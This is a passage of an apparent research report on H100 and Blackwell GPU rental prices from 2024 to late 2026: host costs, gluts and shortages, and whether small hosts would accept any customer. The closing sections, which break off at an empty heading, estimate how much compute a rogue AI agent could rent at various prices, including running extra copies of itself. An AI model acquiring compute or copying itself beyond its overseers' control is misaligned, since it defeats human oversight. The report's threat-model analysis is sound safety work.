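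Amazon's cut reduced the average price of an eight-GPU H100 machine across hyperscalers and neoclouds from $66 to $59 an hour. (Rogers prints "per month", evidently by mistake.) Smaller hosts lost some of their price advantage but were still cheaper than Amazon. From the second quarter of 2025 to October, the bottom of SemiAnalysis' on-demand range fell from $2.50 to $2.20, while the top stayed at $3. Those prices were already falling before June, so Amazon's cut may not have caused even that small drop. The gap between large and small hosts was still wide in September 2026, when *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on an AI research assistant, found H100s at about $7 to $11 an hour from hyperscalers and $2 to $3.50 from specialist clouds.

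TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis, reports that Amazon and the other hyperscalers had left their prices largely unchanged. This is true of Google's list price, but Amazon's announcement contradicts it. The analysis is more convincing on why small hosts had to keep cutting their prices. Most start-ups and research institutions that rent GPUs already rented from a hyperscaler, while ordinary companies usually paid OpenAI or Anthropic for a finished model instead of renting GPUs. This left a growing number of small hosts competing for the few remaining customers.

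### Was this just ordinary depreciation?

Chips lose rental value as newer ones do the same work more cheaply. An industry veteran told KrASIA that rents for a typical AI chip fall by about 80% over five years, so a large drop for the two-year-old H100 was not unusual. At a steady rate, 80% over five years is about 28% a year. The table compares this rate with actual rents, using SemiAnalysis' price history for the American figures and the midpoint of its range for contracts.

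| Price and period | Actual fall | Fall under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese H100 rents, first ten months of 2024 | about 50% | 24% |
| Composite index, second half of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 41% | 30% |
| One-year contract, same period | 33% | 30% |
| Composite index, last quarter of 2024 to October 2025 | 27% | 26% |
| One-year contract, same period | 15% | 26% |

The rule fits American contract prices well up to late 2024, after which they fell more slowly than it predicts. It does not fit Chinese rents, which fell about twice as fast. Short-term rental prices also fell faster than it predicts in 2024, partly because the extreme prices of the shortage were ending.

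The 80% rule may itself be too steep. TrendForce puts the average A100 rent at about $2.40 an hour at the chip's launch in 2020 and $1.65 in 2025, a fall of only 31% in five years. By comparison, even the 33% fall in contract prices in little more than a year looks fast. But the 2025 A100 average covers rents ranging from $0.40 an hour at some small hosts to more than $4 at hyperscalers.

Second-hand prices suggest that chips lose value slowly at first. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building a cheap cluster from discarded GPUs, fits the prices of used A100s and older V100s to the curve P(t) = P₀ · exp(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age, τ sets how quickly the price falls, and β sets whether the loss speeds up or slows down with age. The paper found β above 1 for both chips, so they lost value faster as they aged. By March 2026 a used A100 cost $1,900, 84%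 below its launch price. The H100's rent, however, fell fastest while the chip was new. A sale price differs from a rent because it also covers all the chip's future use, but ordinary ageing should not have caused such an early drop.

Depreciation also can't explain why H100 rents rose after October 2025, when the chip was older and hosts were installing more Blackwell machines. SemiAnalysis recalls that most of the industry had expected rents to keep falling. Depreciation probably accounts for much of the long decline in contract prices, but the sudden fall in short-term rental prices and in prices in China could not have happened without a surplus of machines.

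## How did smaller hosts respond to idle machines?

During the glut of 2024 and 2025, some small hosts and resellers accepted prices that would never repay what their machines had cost, because an idle GPU costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one.

### Full cost and avoidable cost

In 2024, Cheah worked out what an owner could earn from an H100 that cost $50,000 to buy and install. At a starting price of $4.50 an hour, the owner would be in profit after about two years and earn more than 20% a year. At $2.85, the return would drop to about 10%, and below that the owner would do better in the stock market. Below $1.65, the owner would lose money over the life of the chip.

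These thresholds assume that the chip lasts five years, that its rental price gradually falls by half, and that somebody rents it every hour. If the price falls in a straight line from $1.65, it averages about $1.24 over five years and brings in about $54,000, just over the cost of the machine. Cheah himself calls full occupancy unreasonable. If customers rent the chip only 70% of the time, the thresholds rise to about $4.07 and $2.36.

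Cheah's figure of $50,000 per GPU is on the high side. Patel and Nishball estimate that a whole cluster, including the network but not storage, costs $283,000 to $318,000 per eight-GPU server, or about $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU. A host that bought carefully could survive at lower rental prices than Cheah's thresholds suggest.

Feng and Stiller (2026) give a more recent estimate in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, a paper on how AI companies bill for computing that their users never see. They put the cost of owning and housing a GPU at about $2.40 for each busy hour, based on assumptions rather than any host's accounts. They start with a $285,000 server, add 18% for networking and storage, and spread the total over five years at 9.33% interest. Operations cost another 3.5% of the purchase price each year, and the data centre charges $150 a month for each kilowatt of power capacity. Together these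 come to about $1.70 per GPU for every hour, busy or not. Feng and Stiller assume 70% utilisation, so each busy hour has to bring in about $2.40, compared with $1.90 at 90% utilisation and $3.40 at 50%.

Electricity is extra. Feng and Stiller multiply the server's 10.2-kilowatt draw by 1.1 for overhead and price electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. At full power, each GPU therefore uses about $0.21 of electricity an hour (10.2 × 1.1 × $0.15 ÷ 8). The data centre's monthly charge adds about $0.29, for a total of $0.50 an hour.

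The price of the chip shouldn't affect whether an owner accepts a low offer, because that money is already spent. Only the avoidable cost matters, meaning what the owner saves by leaving the machine idle. Electricity is mostly avoidable, although an idle GPU that is switched on still draws 10% to 15% of its rated power in Feng and Stiller's model. The data centre's charge may be unavoidable. In Bisnow's *Booming AI Startups Concern Some Data Center Executives*, the lawyer Jeffrey Moerdler describes neoclouds that sign 15-year leases on data centres but rent out GPUs by the hour, day or month, or for three years at most. A host with such a lease owes the money whether or not its servers are running, so its avoidable cost is closer to $0.21 than to $0.50.

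The table applies the $0.21 avoidable cost and the $1.70 fixed cost to several prices from the H100's history. The last column is the fixed cost divided by what remains of the price after electricity.

| Price per GPU-hour | Gain over leaving the GPU idle | Utilisation needed to cover all costs |
|---|---|---|
| $4.70 (launch, 2023) | $4.49 | 38% |
| $2.60 (on demand, October 2025) | $2.39 | 71% |
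| $2.00 (the usual figure for late 2024) | $1.79 | 95% |
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $1.49 | over 100% |
| $0.40 (sales that Evan Conrad of SF Compute recalls) | $0.19 | over 100% |

An owner who has already paid for the chip gains by renting it out at any of these prices, even the two that are too low ever to recover its cost. The 40-cent sales make sense for a host that was tied to a lease, but they are below $0.50, so a host that could have stopped paying the data centre would have done better to switch its machines off.

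Resellers could charge even less. A start-up that has prepaid for a cluster has normally paid for the electricity as part of the rent, so almost anything it earns from spare machines, after the marketplace's fee, is a gain.

Debt adds to the pressure on small hosts, which usually borrow at higher rates than the largest ones, according to Patel and Nishball. Raising the interest rate in Feng and Stiller's model from 9.33% to 15% increases the full cost from about $2.40 to $2.70 per busy hour. The avoidable cost stays at $0.21, so the host needs more money to survive but still gains from any offer above that amount.

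### Discounts, auctions and shorter terms

Cutting the posted price can be an expensive way to fill idle machines, because customers who would have paid the old price get the discount too. Suppose a host has 100 GPUs, with 70 rented at $2.60 an hour and 30 idle. After electricity, the host makes about $167 an hour. Cutting the price to $2.00 raises this to $179 if the host rents out every GPU, but lowers it to $161 if ten stay idle. If the host keeps its posted price and auctions the 30 idle GPUs at $1.00 each, it makes $191.

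The auction works only if regular customers don't move to it. Still, the example helps explain why hosts left posted prices unchanged for long periods while the same chips sold for much less elsewhere.

SemiAnalysis confirms that before late 2025, hosts prioritised keeping their GPUs rented. They had far more unrented GPUs than later, and several neoclouds would compete for the same customer with very low offers. Hosts also wanted to earn as much as possible from their chips before the next generation pushed rents down. Holding out for a better price risked leaving the chips idle and then having to rent them for less.

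Owners of spare clusters sold computing time at a fixed rate, by auction, or through a listing on an open marketplace, according to Cheah. He thinks the auctions and listings did most to push prices down. Patel and Nishball describe platforms that would set up a cluster and find customers for an owner with no experience of either. In return, the platform took a share of the revenue, which might not be visible to the customer.

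Some older hosts had protected themselves with the long contracts of 2023. Cheah explains that they had lost money when GPU rents collapsed after an earlier cryptocurrency boom and did not want to do so again. When the glut came, they still had income from those contracts, while their customers had the idle machines.

Minimum rental terms also became shorter. SF Compute's founders had to accept a full year, but by August 2024 auctions offered terms of days or weeks. Some venture-capital funds built clusters for the companies they invested in. Patel and Nishball report that these funds would lend a company 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for a short period, at well below neocloud prices, in exchange for shares.

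Billing by the second is weaker evidence of pressure from idle machines. *Agora* (McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam, 2025, since revised) surveyed six neoclouds and four hyperscalers and found that billing by the second was replacing hourly rental, mainly in self-service offers. Hyperscalers made the change too, so it can't have been just a response to small hosts' idle machines.

McDougall and colleagues propose charging customers according to how heavily they use the chip, with bills ranging from 25% to 150% of the ordinary price. A host that kept the same customers would earn slightly less, so it would gain only if the lower bills attracted new ones. The scheme raised revenue in 86% of simulated cases where the host was serving 15% to 30% of its potential customers, but in only 10% of cases where it was serving more than 60%. The simulations don't show what hosts actually did, but they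 suggest that hosts with few customers have the most to gain from attracting small, occasional users.

Cloud companies have long used free credits to attract start-ups, but it is unclear how much small hosts relied on them to fill idle H100s.

It is also unclear whether small hosts sought software agents as customers during the glut. The nearest example is Cheah's company, Featherless.AI, which in 2024 offered unlimited requests to about 2,000 open models from $10 a month. Cheah suggested using the service for AI agents running in the background. But Featherless sold access to models rather than control of a GPU, and Cheah was addressing the people who ran the agents. Selling GPU time directly to an agent with its own money would be a much larger step.

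Hosts dropped most of this flexibility once their machines were no longer idle. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis found hosts asking for longer contracts and larger advance payments, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. The speed of the reversal is good evidence that the generous terms had depended on the glut.

One exception was the host Voltage Park, which still listed the H100 at $1.99 an hour with no contract in July 2026, according to Spheron's *Voltage Park Is Now Lightning AI* (2026). Spheron competes with Voltage Park, and a listed price doesn't prove that any machines were available. On Feng and Stiller's figures, a host charging $1.99 would have to rent out about 96% of its GPU-hours to cover its costs.

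### Failures, mergers and used chips

Renting a machine below full cost keeps it in use but doesn't repay the loan on it. The clearest known failure is Genesis Cloud, a Munich host founded in 2018 that had 24 employees and $6.6 million in funding. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* relies on a Reddit post and the company's homepage. The homepage is good evidence that the company was closing, because it gave the name as "Genesis Cloud GmbH i.L.", and "i.L." is the German abbreviation for "in liquidation". Falling rents are a plausible cause, but Bizety had little public information to work from.

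Voltage Park grew through deals instead. It bought TensorDock, another GPU rental company, in March 2025, according to PrivSource's *Lightning AI Merges with Voltage Park to Create an AI-Native Cloud* (2026). In January 2026, it merged with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. PrivSource puts the combined company's fleet at more than 35,000 GPUs, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Voltage Park, puts the combined company's value at more than $2.5 billion.

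The TensorDock purchase happened during the glut, but H100 contract prices were already rising by the time of the Lightning merger. Voltage Park reported in its merger announcement that the combined company's annual recurring revenue had grown from $18 million to more than $500 million since 2024. Companies choose flattering figures for such announcements, but even so, the merger doesn't look like a rescue.

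These cases come from a large field. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds in November 2025. Patel and Nishball had followed only a few dozen a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from wider tracking, but it is hard to reconcile with a wave of closures. Nanos and colleagues rated 84 of the 209, and those 84 appear to make up 95% of the market by volume. If so, about 125 small providers share the other 5%, and one of them could close without many people noticing.

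By late 2026, investors were more worried about debt than about idle machines. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) cites an analysis by the research firm GlobalData, which found that revenue had more than doubled at both CoreWeave and Nebius. But neoclouds were spending far more cash than they earned, and their net debt had risen sharply since the start of the year. GlobalData expects hosts without strong backing to merge or sell themselves. In October, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* had described similar worries among investors.

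Gartner (2026) forecast that AI companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they keep spending at their current pace. It also estimated that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by then to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return.

GPUs stay on the market after a write-down or a bankruptcy. The specialists quoted in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect a failing host to restructure or sell its machines, probably with new prices for customers. The buyer may also have lower costs. If it paid half the machines' original price, the full cost in Feng and Stiller's model would fall from about $2.40 to about $1.40 per busy hour. In a glut, failures could therefore prolong low prices. In late 2026, however, a buyer would have less reason to offer discounts because, according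 to one of Kulp's specialists, replacement capacity was very hard to find.

An owner can also sell the chips instead of renting them out. At $0.40 an hour, the lowest A100 rent in TrendForce's figures, a fully rented A100 would earn $1,900, the price of a used one, in about 14 months, even if it used as much electricity as an H100. Selling therefore makes most sense for an owner who can't keep the chip rented. But second-hand prices don't show whether the sellers were struggling hosts or large companies disposing of old equipment, and there is little evidence that small hosts sold off H100s.

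Owners would have less reason to rent out GPUs for a few cents more than the electricity costs if they could resell them at a good price. McDougall and colleagues, one of whom works for Nvidia, note that in mid-2026 Nvidia arranged a $500 billion package to finance data centres, built around a guarantee that ageing chips would keep some resale value.

### Would hosts take anyone?

Refusing a customer costs a host much more in a glut, and hosts with idle machines are often said to take anyone. Suppose someone wants an eight-GPU server for 30 days at $2.00 per GPU-hour. Refusing costs the host about $10,300 after electricity if the server would otherwise stand idle, but only about $340 if another customer would take it a day later at the same price.

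Smaller hosts changed their prices, contract lengths and ways of selling, but these documented changes don't show that any host accepted a customer it believed to be dangerous. A host can cut its prices without lowering its standards, as the venture-capital funds did when they offered some of the cheapest large clusters only to companies they had ties with. Most of the extra customers were probably harmless. Cheah expected cheap H100s to attract hobbyists, developers and engineers who wanted to experiment with open models.

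The claim that smaller hosts would rent to anyone comes closest to the truth for owners who listed spare machines on a marketplace. They didn't need to relax their own rules, because the marketplace now decided who could rent. Their openness to renters therefore depended on the marketplace's identity checks and payment rules.

A direct test would compare how often the same host turned customers away in 2024 and in 2026, but hosts rarely publish such figures. Even a higher refusal rate in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because SemiAnalysis found that hosts used their stronger position to get higher prices, longer contracts and larger upfront payments, and a customer who can meet those terms isn't necessarily safer than one who can't.

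## Why did prices rise in 2026, and is a new glut starting?

H100 rents rose in 2026 because demand for running AI models grew faster than hosts could add machines, and existing customers kept theirs. Rents for the newest chips rose steeply in the autumn, then fell in November. There was not yet a glut at the start of December 2026, but at least one large host was cutting prices to find customers, and a great deal of new capacity was due in 2027.

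### From $1.70 to more than $3

The price of one-year H100 contracts bottomed out at $1.70 in October 2025. SemiAnalysis recorded a price above $2 by late January 2026 and a further rise of 15% to 20% by the second half of February. It expected another rise of 15% to 20% by the end of March.

Those rises don't quite fit the company's own index, which stood at $2.35 in March. Two of them would take a $2 price to between $2.65 and $2.90. The larger numbers may come from the newest and most urgent deals, or from the last days of March, after that month's survey. The index's 38% rise over five months is the safer figure.

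Availability was a bigger problem than price. Renters took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February, and by March they could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, which is only eight servers, half the hosts it asked had nothing left. Most had no chips of that generation coming off contract either. On Amazon's cloud, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s. Customers had also booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

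On-demand customers made the shortage worse by keeping their machines even after hosts raised prices. They would normally stop renting when a job ended, but it can be worth paying for an idle server if they may not be able to find another the next week. Some of the GPUs that hosts counted as rented in early 2026 may therefore have been idle.

Prices jumped again in late summer. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives Ornn's H100 price on September 7 as $3.28, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get enough Blackwell chips, or their Rubin successors, were apparently turning back to the H100.

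That peak seems to have been brief. EconoTimes quoted the index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 on October 16, up 4.6% in 30 days, so it was about $2.62 in mid-September. EconoTimes doesn't name the index. If it was Ornn's, the price fell by a fifth in little more than a week; if not, two publishers' measures of the same chip differed by a fifth. Either way, $3.28 is a poor guide to what most renters paid that autumn.

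EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the most recent H100 price, $2.95 on November 28, up 2.1% that week. In the table, prices marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Date | H100 price per GPU-hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| Late January 2026 | over $2.00 | One-year contract |
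| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-September 2026 | about $2.62 | Completed neocloud rentals |
| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |
| November 21, 2026 | about $2.89 | "Implied" rental price |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" rental price |

The table mixes one-year contracts with short rentals, so the difference between $1.70 and $2.95 doesn't measure how much prices rose. Advertised on-demand prices allow a fairer comparison. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range was $2.60 in October 2025, and the median advertised price a year later was $3.53, or 36% more. That figure is rough because the two samples cover different hosts, but it is close to the 38% rise in one-year contract prices by March. Renting an H100 probably became about a third more expensive over the year.

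### Coding agents, memory prices and renewed contracts

SemiAnalysis identifies agents as the largest cause of the price rise. Agents carry out a long series of steps on their own instead of answering one question, and people often run several at once, so someone using agents can consume far more computing power than someone using a chatbot. The most visible example was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion about three months later.

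Open-weight models also began to raise demand for GPUs, after doing little to absorb the surplus of 2024 and early 2025. SemiAnalysis names their rapid adoption in late 2025 as the first sign of the coming shortage. Models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 then brought in more users, and image and video generators increased demand further. AI laboratories had also raised new money and were spending much of it on GPUs.

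Some of this demand went to the H100 by choice, because it could still be the cheapest chip for certain training jobs.

On the supply side, memory chips became very expensive. In January 2026, contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by much more than the extra memory cost them. Some hosts postponed or abandoned planned clusters because of the new prices.

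Feng and Stiller's cost model helps explain why. If a server cost 20% more than they assumed, the full cost of owning and housing a GPU would rise from about $2.40 to about $2.80 per busy hour. A host buying H100s at that price would have lost money on a one-year contract at March's $2.35. A host that had bought its machines in 2024 did not face the higher server cost and could collect the higher rent.

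Large AI developers took up supply by signing five-year contracts for new clusters and renewing their old H100 and H200 contracts, in some cases for four years. Unlike in 2024, few old machines came back to the rental market. The developers also rented additional GPUs on shorter terms, competing directly with smaller companies.

SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. The timing suggests that demand pushed prices up first, since H100 rental prices began rising in late 2025 and the largest memory price increases came in January. High server prices also can't explain why hosts ran out of H100s that were already installed, but they probably made the shortage longer and more severe by limiting the supply of new machines.

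The shortage then reinforced itself for a while. Hosts that saw rents rising ordered more hardware before it could get more expensive, and their orders pushed up hardware prices. The same thing had happened before the 2024 glut.

### Hosts gain the upper hand

By early 2026, customers were now having to compete for clusters, and hosts could choose the start and end dates that suited them. Because rents were rising every month, a host lost little by spending a few extra weeks looking for a customer who would pay more or commit for longer. Some AI laboratories agreed to pay over 20% in advance on contracts of four years or more, which had been unusual for such long deals.

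Hosts whose contracts were about to expire gained the most, because they could charge the new prices soonest. A host that had signed a three-year contract when prices were lowest had to keep charging the old price until the contract ended.

By October 2026, customers were paying a very large premium for short commitments. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what several hosts earn per megawatt of capacity each year. The table's last column converts this into a price per GPU-hour, using SemiAnalysis' rule that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s and assuming every chip is rented all year.

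| Customer's commitment | Contracts | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years | IREN | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| Five years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.40 |
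| Five years | Nscale (average) | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Five years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different services, may not all be for GB300s, and come from companies that don't all count megawatts the same way. Still, a five-year customer was paying between a quarter and a half of what CoreWeave's short-term customers paid.

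The gap suggests that both sides expected the shortage to ease. A host that expected to earn $9.50 an hour for the next five years would have been unlikely to accept half of that. Part of the gap may also come from older contracts that hosts signed when rents were lower, and hosts accept less for a long contract because it is safer.

B200 prices show the same pattern within a single chip. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item from 钛媒体, reported Silicon Data's figures on December 4, comparing November 2026 with May. Spot prices were up 28%, one-year contracts 22% and two-year contracts 14%. A two-year contract signed in November would run until late 2028, so its price had to account for the chips likely to arrive before then. The B200's prices also rose more than those of the H100 and the A100.

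### The price cuts of November

On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it was seeing signs of "a broader pricing cooldown", according to the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius each fell 11% that day. SemiAnalysis' main example was SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents out GPUs on a very large scale.

According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report, SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%, from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, which brought prices for small customers roughly into line with those for large ones such as Anthropic and Google.

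SpaceX's old price was probably just out of date. On November 24, Ornn's price for the B300 was 24% below its mid-October peak. On November 28, EconoTimes reported a B300 price of $10.85, down 5.7% in a week. If the two sets of prices are comparable, the October peak was about $14 to $15. SpaceX had kept charging small customers that peak price for a month after the market fell, and its cut brought its price back in line with what other hosts were getting.

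The second piece of news was that Anthropic would reportedly not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's H200 price of $6.53. But Ornn's price was for November, and a discount for 2027 would make sense if rents were likely to fall in the meantime. The offer didn't immediately lower the current price, as EconoTimes reported the H200 at $6.88 four days later.

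Anthropic's reasons are unclear. In May it had agreed to use more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, so the 50,000 H200s equal less than a quarter of that number. Anthropic may have needed less computing than it expected, or it may have wanted newer chips for the same money. Its share prospectus shows that the minimum terms of some of its contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave with 90 days' notice. A company in that position might also say it is leaving as a negotiating tactic. As of November 27, neither company had confirmed the report, and 自由時報 noted that SemiAnalysis' original was not public.

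All this followed an unusual autumn for the prices of newer chips. The table compares Ornn's prices in early September with the EconoTimes prices for late November, and shows how far each chip's price had fallen from its October or November peak in Ornn's data.

| Chip | September 7 | November 28 | Change | Fall from peak by November 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% | n/a |
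| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% | 16% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% | 9% |
| B300 | n/a | $10.85 | n/a | 24% |

The H200's rental price fell 16% to $6.53, which implies a peak of almost $7.80 in early November, up about 70% in two months. Even after the fall, the price was about 40% higher than in September.

The H100 did not share in that boom. Renting an H100 cost about 70% as much as renting an H200 in early September and 43% as much in late November. The H200 is essentially the same processor with more and faster memory, so a large model needs fewer of them, and renters may have become more willing to pay for that. Still, it is odd that the gap widened so quickly, and the H200 price may depend on a small number of large deals.

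### New supply or weaker demand?

On December 4, SemiAnalysis published a firmer number, a 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices from October to November. It was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The publication date comes from 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系* (2026), an automatically written news item.

SemiAnalysis attributed the price drop to new supply, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For most of 2026, AI laboratories and hyperscalers had taken nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, because they could raise money more easily than anyone else. That left almost no trade in contracts of under three years, and the few deals were at distorted prices. By November, hosts had capacity to offer again, more customers were signing, and prices settled at a lower level.

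The new capacity came from three places. Nvidia was working with smaller hosts, including Firmus and GMI, to bring more than 600 megawatts online, most of it for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts without waiting for customers to sign. A new American rule on renting chips to foreign customers meant that hosts of another 300 megawatts needed other tenants. By SemiAnalysis' rule of thumb, 600 megawatts can power about 290,000 GB300s and 3 gigawatts more than 1.4 million, although SpaceX will presumably keep some of its capacity for Grok.

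Little of this capacity had to be running in November to affect the price. A customer could already negotiate for up to 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, so anyone who could wait three months had no reason to accept October's prices.

SemiAnalysis reports lower prices and more deals, which is what extra supply would produce. If customers had lost interest, both prices and the number of deals should have fallen. This is a good argument, but it depends on the number of deals, which outsiders can't check.

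Musk said the market had split in two, with rents falling for clusters of up to about 5,000 GPUs that didn't need fast connections and rising, sometimes a lot, for large, tightly connected ones. He was more likely responding to the earlier news about SpaceX's price cuts than to the 10% figure, which the Chinese reports say he was answering. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he made the same point on November 28, six days before SemiAnalysis published that figure.

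SpaceX's cuts for small clusters fit what Musk said. His claim that large clusters are getting more expensive has less support. He gave no prices for them, and SpaceX has an obvious interest in customers believing the claim. Musk also said that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, but that can happen without any customer paying more, such as when newer chips make up a larger share of what SpaceX rents out. If buyers can bargain over 20,000 GB300s at once, the easing has probably spread to clusters much larger than 5,000 GPUs.

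The disagreement hardly matters for a rogue AI agent, which would probably rent only a server or two, because Musk and SemiAnalysis agree that small customers were getting better prices on Blackwell chips.

Musk also wanted to rent GPUs from other companies. According to 凤凰网, SpaceX was urgently looking for GB300s to run Grok, which would free all the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. It would consider only machines that were already running. So SpaceX was looking for tenants to take 50,000 older chips in 2027 while struggling to find enough new ones immediately. This fits a market in which good machines were still scarce in December but were expected to be plentiful within months.

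Demand also showed some signs of weakening. In the spring, SemiAnalysis argued that AI tools returned perhaps five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. By November, companies were watching their spending more closely. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-spending company Ramp, who found that the heaviest corporate users of AI were slowing their spending the fastest. They had learned that a fairly cheap model could do much of the work.

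Use can grow faster than spending, however, when prices fall. Phillips reports that use had surged while cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made prices per token collapse. Hosts rent out computing by the hour, and producing more tokens generally takes more hours, unless the models are smaller or the software is more efficient.

The greater danger for hosts is that their customers run short of money. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% after late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that rented B200s at market rates and charged Anthropic's prices would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep the same margin (1.48 ÷ 0.51). Most large developers needed a smaller increase, because they have long contracts and don't pay the market rate on all their chips. But rents can't keep rising for long while token prices are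 halving.

### Is this a glut?

Prices in late 2026 were still well above those of a year earlier, but this doesn't rule out a glut, because hosts can keep prices high for some time while rentable GPUs sit idle. Utilisation, the share of rentable GPUs in use, would be better evidence, but the reports from November and December are nearly all about prices.

The strongest case for a glut comes from The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Unsold servers are a warning, but they add to the supply of rentable GPUs only once a host buys and installs them.

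The same goes for many of Amazon's idle chips. In October, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment every month, although some of its sites weren't ready and had no electricity to run it. Customers couldn't rent the GPUs at those sites.

Resale by AI companies is closer to what happened in 2024. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who report that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use (summarised in Faisal 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). The start-ups were still paying for the machines while they stood idle between training runs, and one well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. These GPUs were idle and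 rentable, so they do count. But the resale market was still small, and these companies only had gaps between training runs, whereas the start-ups of 2024 had given up on training.

On this evidence, there was no general glut at the start of December 2026. The H100 cost slightly more to rent than it had a week or a month earlier, H200 and B200 prices were rising again, and SpaceX was publicly asking for GB300s. The 10% fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices is better described as the end of an extreme shortage, at least for customers who could wait until February.

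A glut in 2027 is quite possible. In June, JPMorgan estimated that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, compared with 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh. Some will have to wait for electricity, as Amazon's did, and AI developers will keep many for themselves. Demand could grow enough to use the rest, as it did when Blackwell arrived. The first test will come between January and March, when Anthropic's minimum terms with SpaceX run out, the 50,000 H200s come up for rent and the first of the new GB300 contracts begin.

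## How much more compute can a rogue agent rent when prices fall?

A given sum rents four times as many GPU-hours at $2 an hour as at $8. Price limits how much a rogue agent could rent, but doesn't determine whether a host would accept it as a customer. The limit matters most to an agent that can barely pay its rent, and less to one that can steal computing power or switch to a more efficient model.

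### From one server to thousands

A month has about 730 hours, so renting an eight-GPU server for a month uses about 5,840 GPU-hours. For several prices from the H100's history, the table gives the monthly rent for such a server, the number of H100s that $100 million would rent for a year, and the yearly cost of renting 10,000 H100s.

| Price per GPU-hour | One server for a month | H100s for $100 million a year | 10,000 H100s for a year |
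|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $9,900 | 6,700 | $149 million |
| $2.00 (the usual figure for late 2024) | $11,700 | 5,700 | $175 million |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | $13,700 | 4,900 | $206 million |
| $3.28 (September 2026) | $19,200 | 3,500 | $287 million |
| $8.00 (2023 peak) | $46,700 | 1,400 | $701 million |

These figures ignore storage, networking and discounts, and the $1.70 and $2.35 rates require a one-year contract. The server cost about $15,200 a month at the on-demand midpoint of $2.60 in October 2025, and $20,600 at the median advertised price of $3.53 a year later. The 2026 price rise added about $5,400 to the monthly bill, after the fall from the 2023 peak had cut it by more than $31,000.

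If GPU rental prices halve, a rogue agent could use the same budget to run a second copy of itself or to let the first copy work longer on each problem. The extra working time can make the agent more capable. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power before stopping.

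### When does a server pay for itself?

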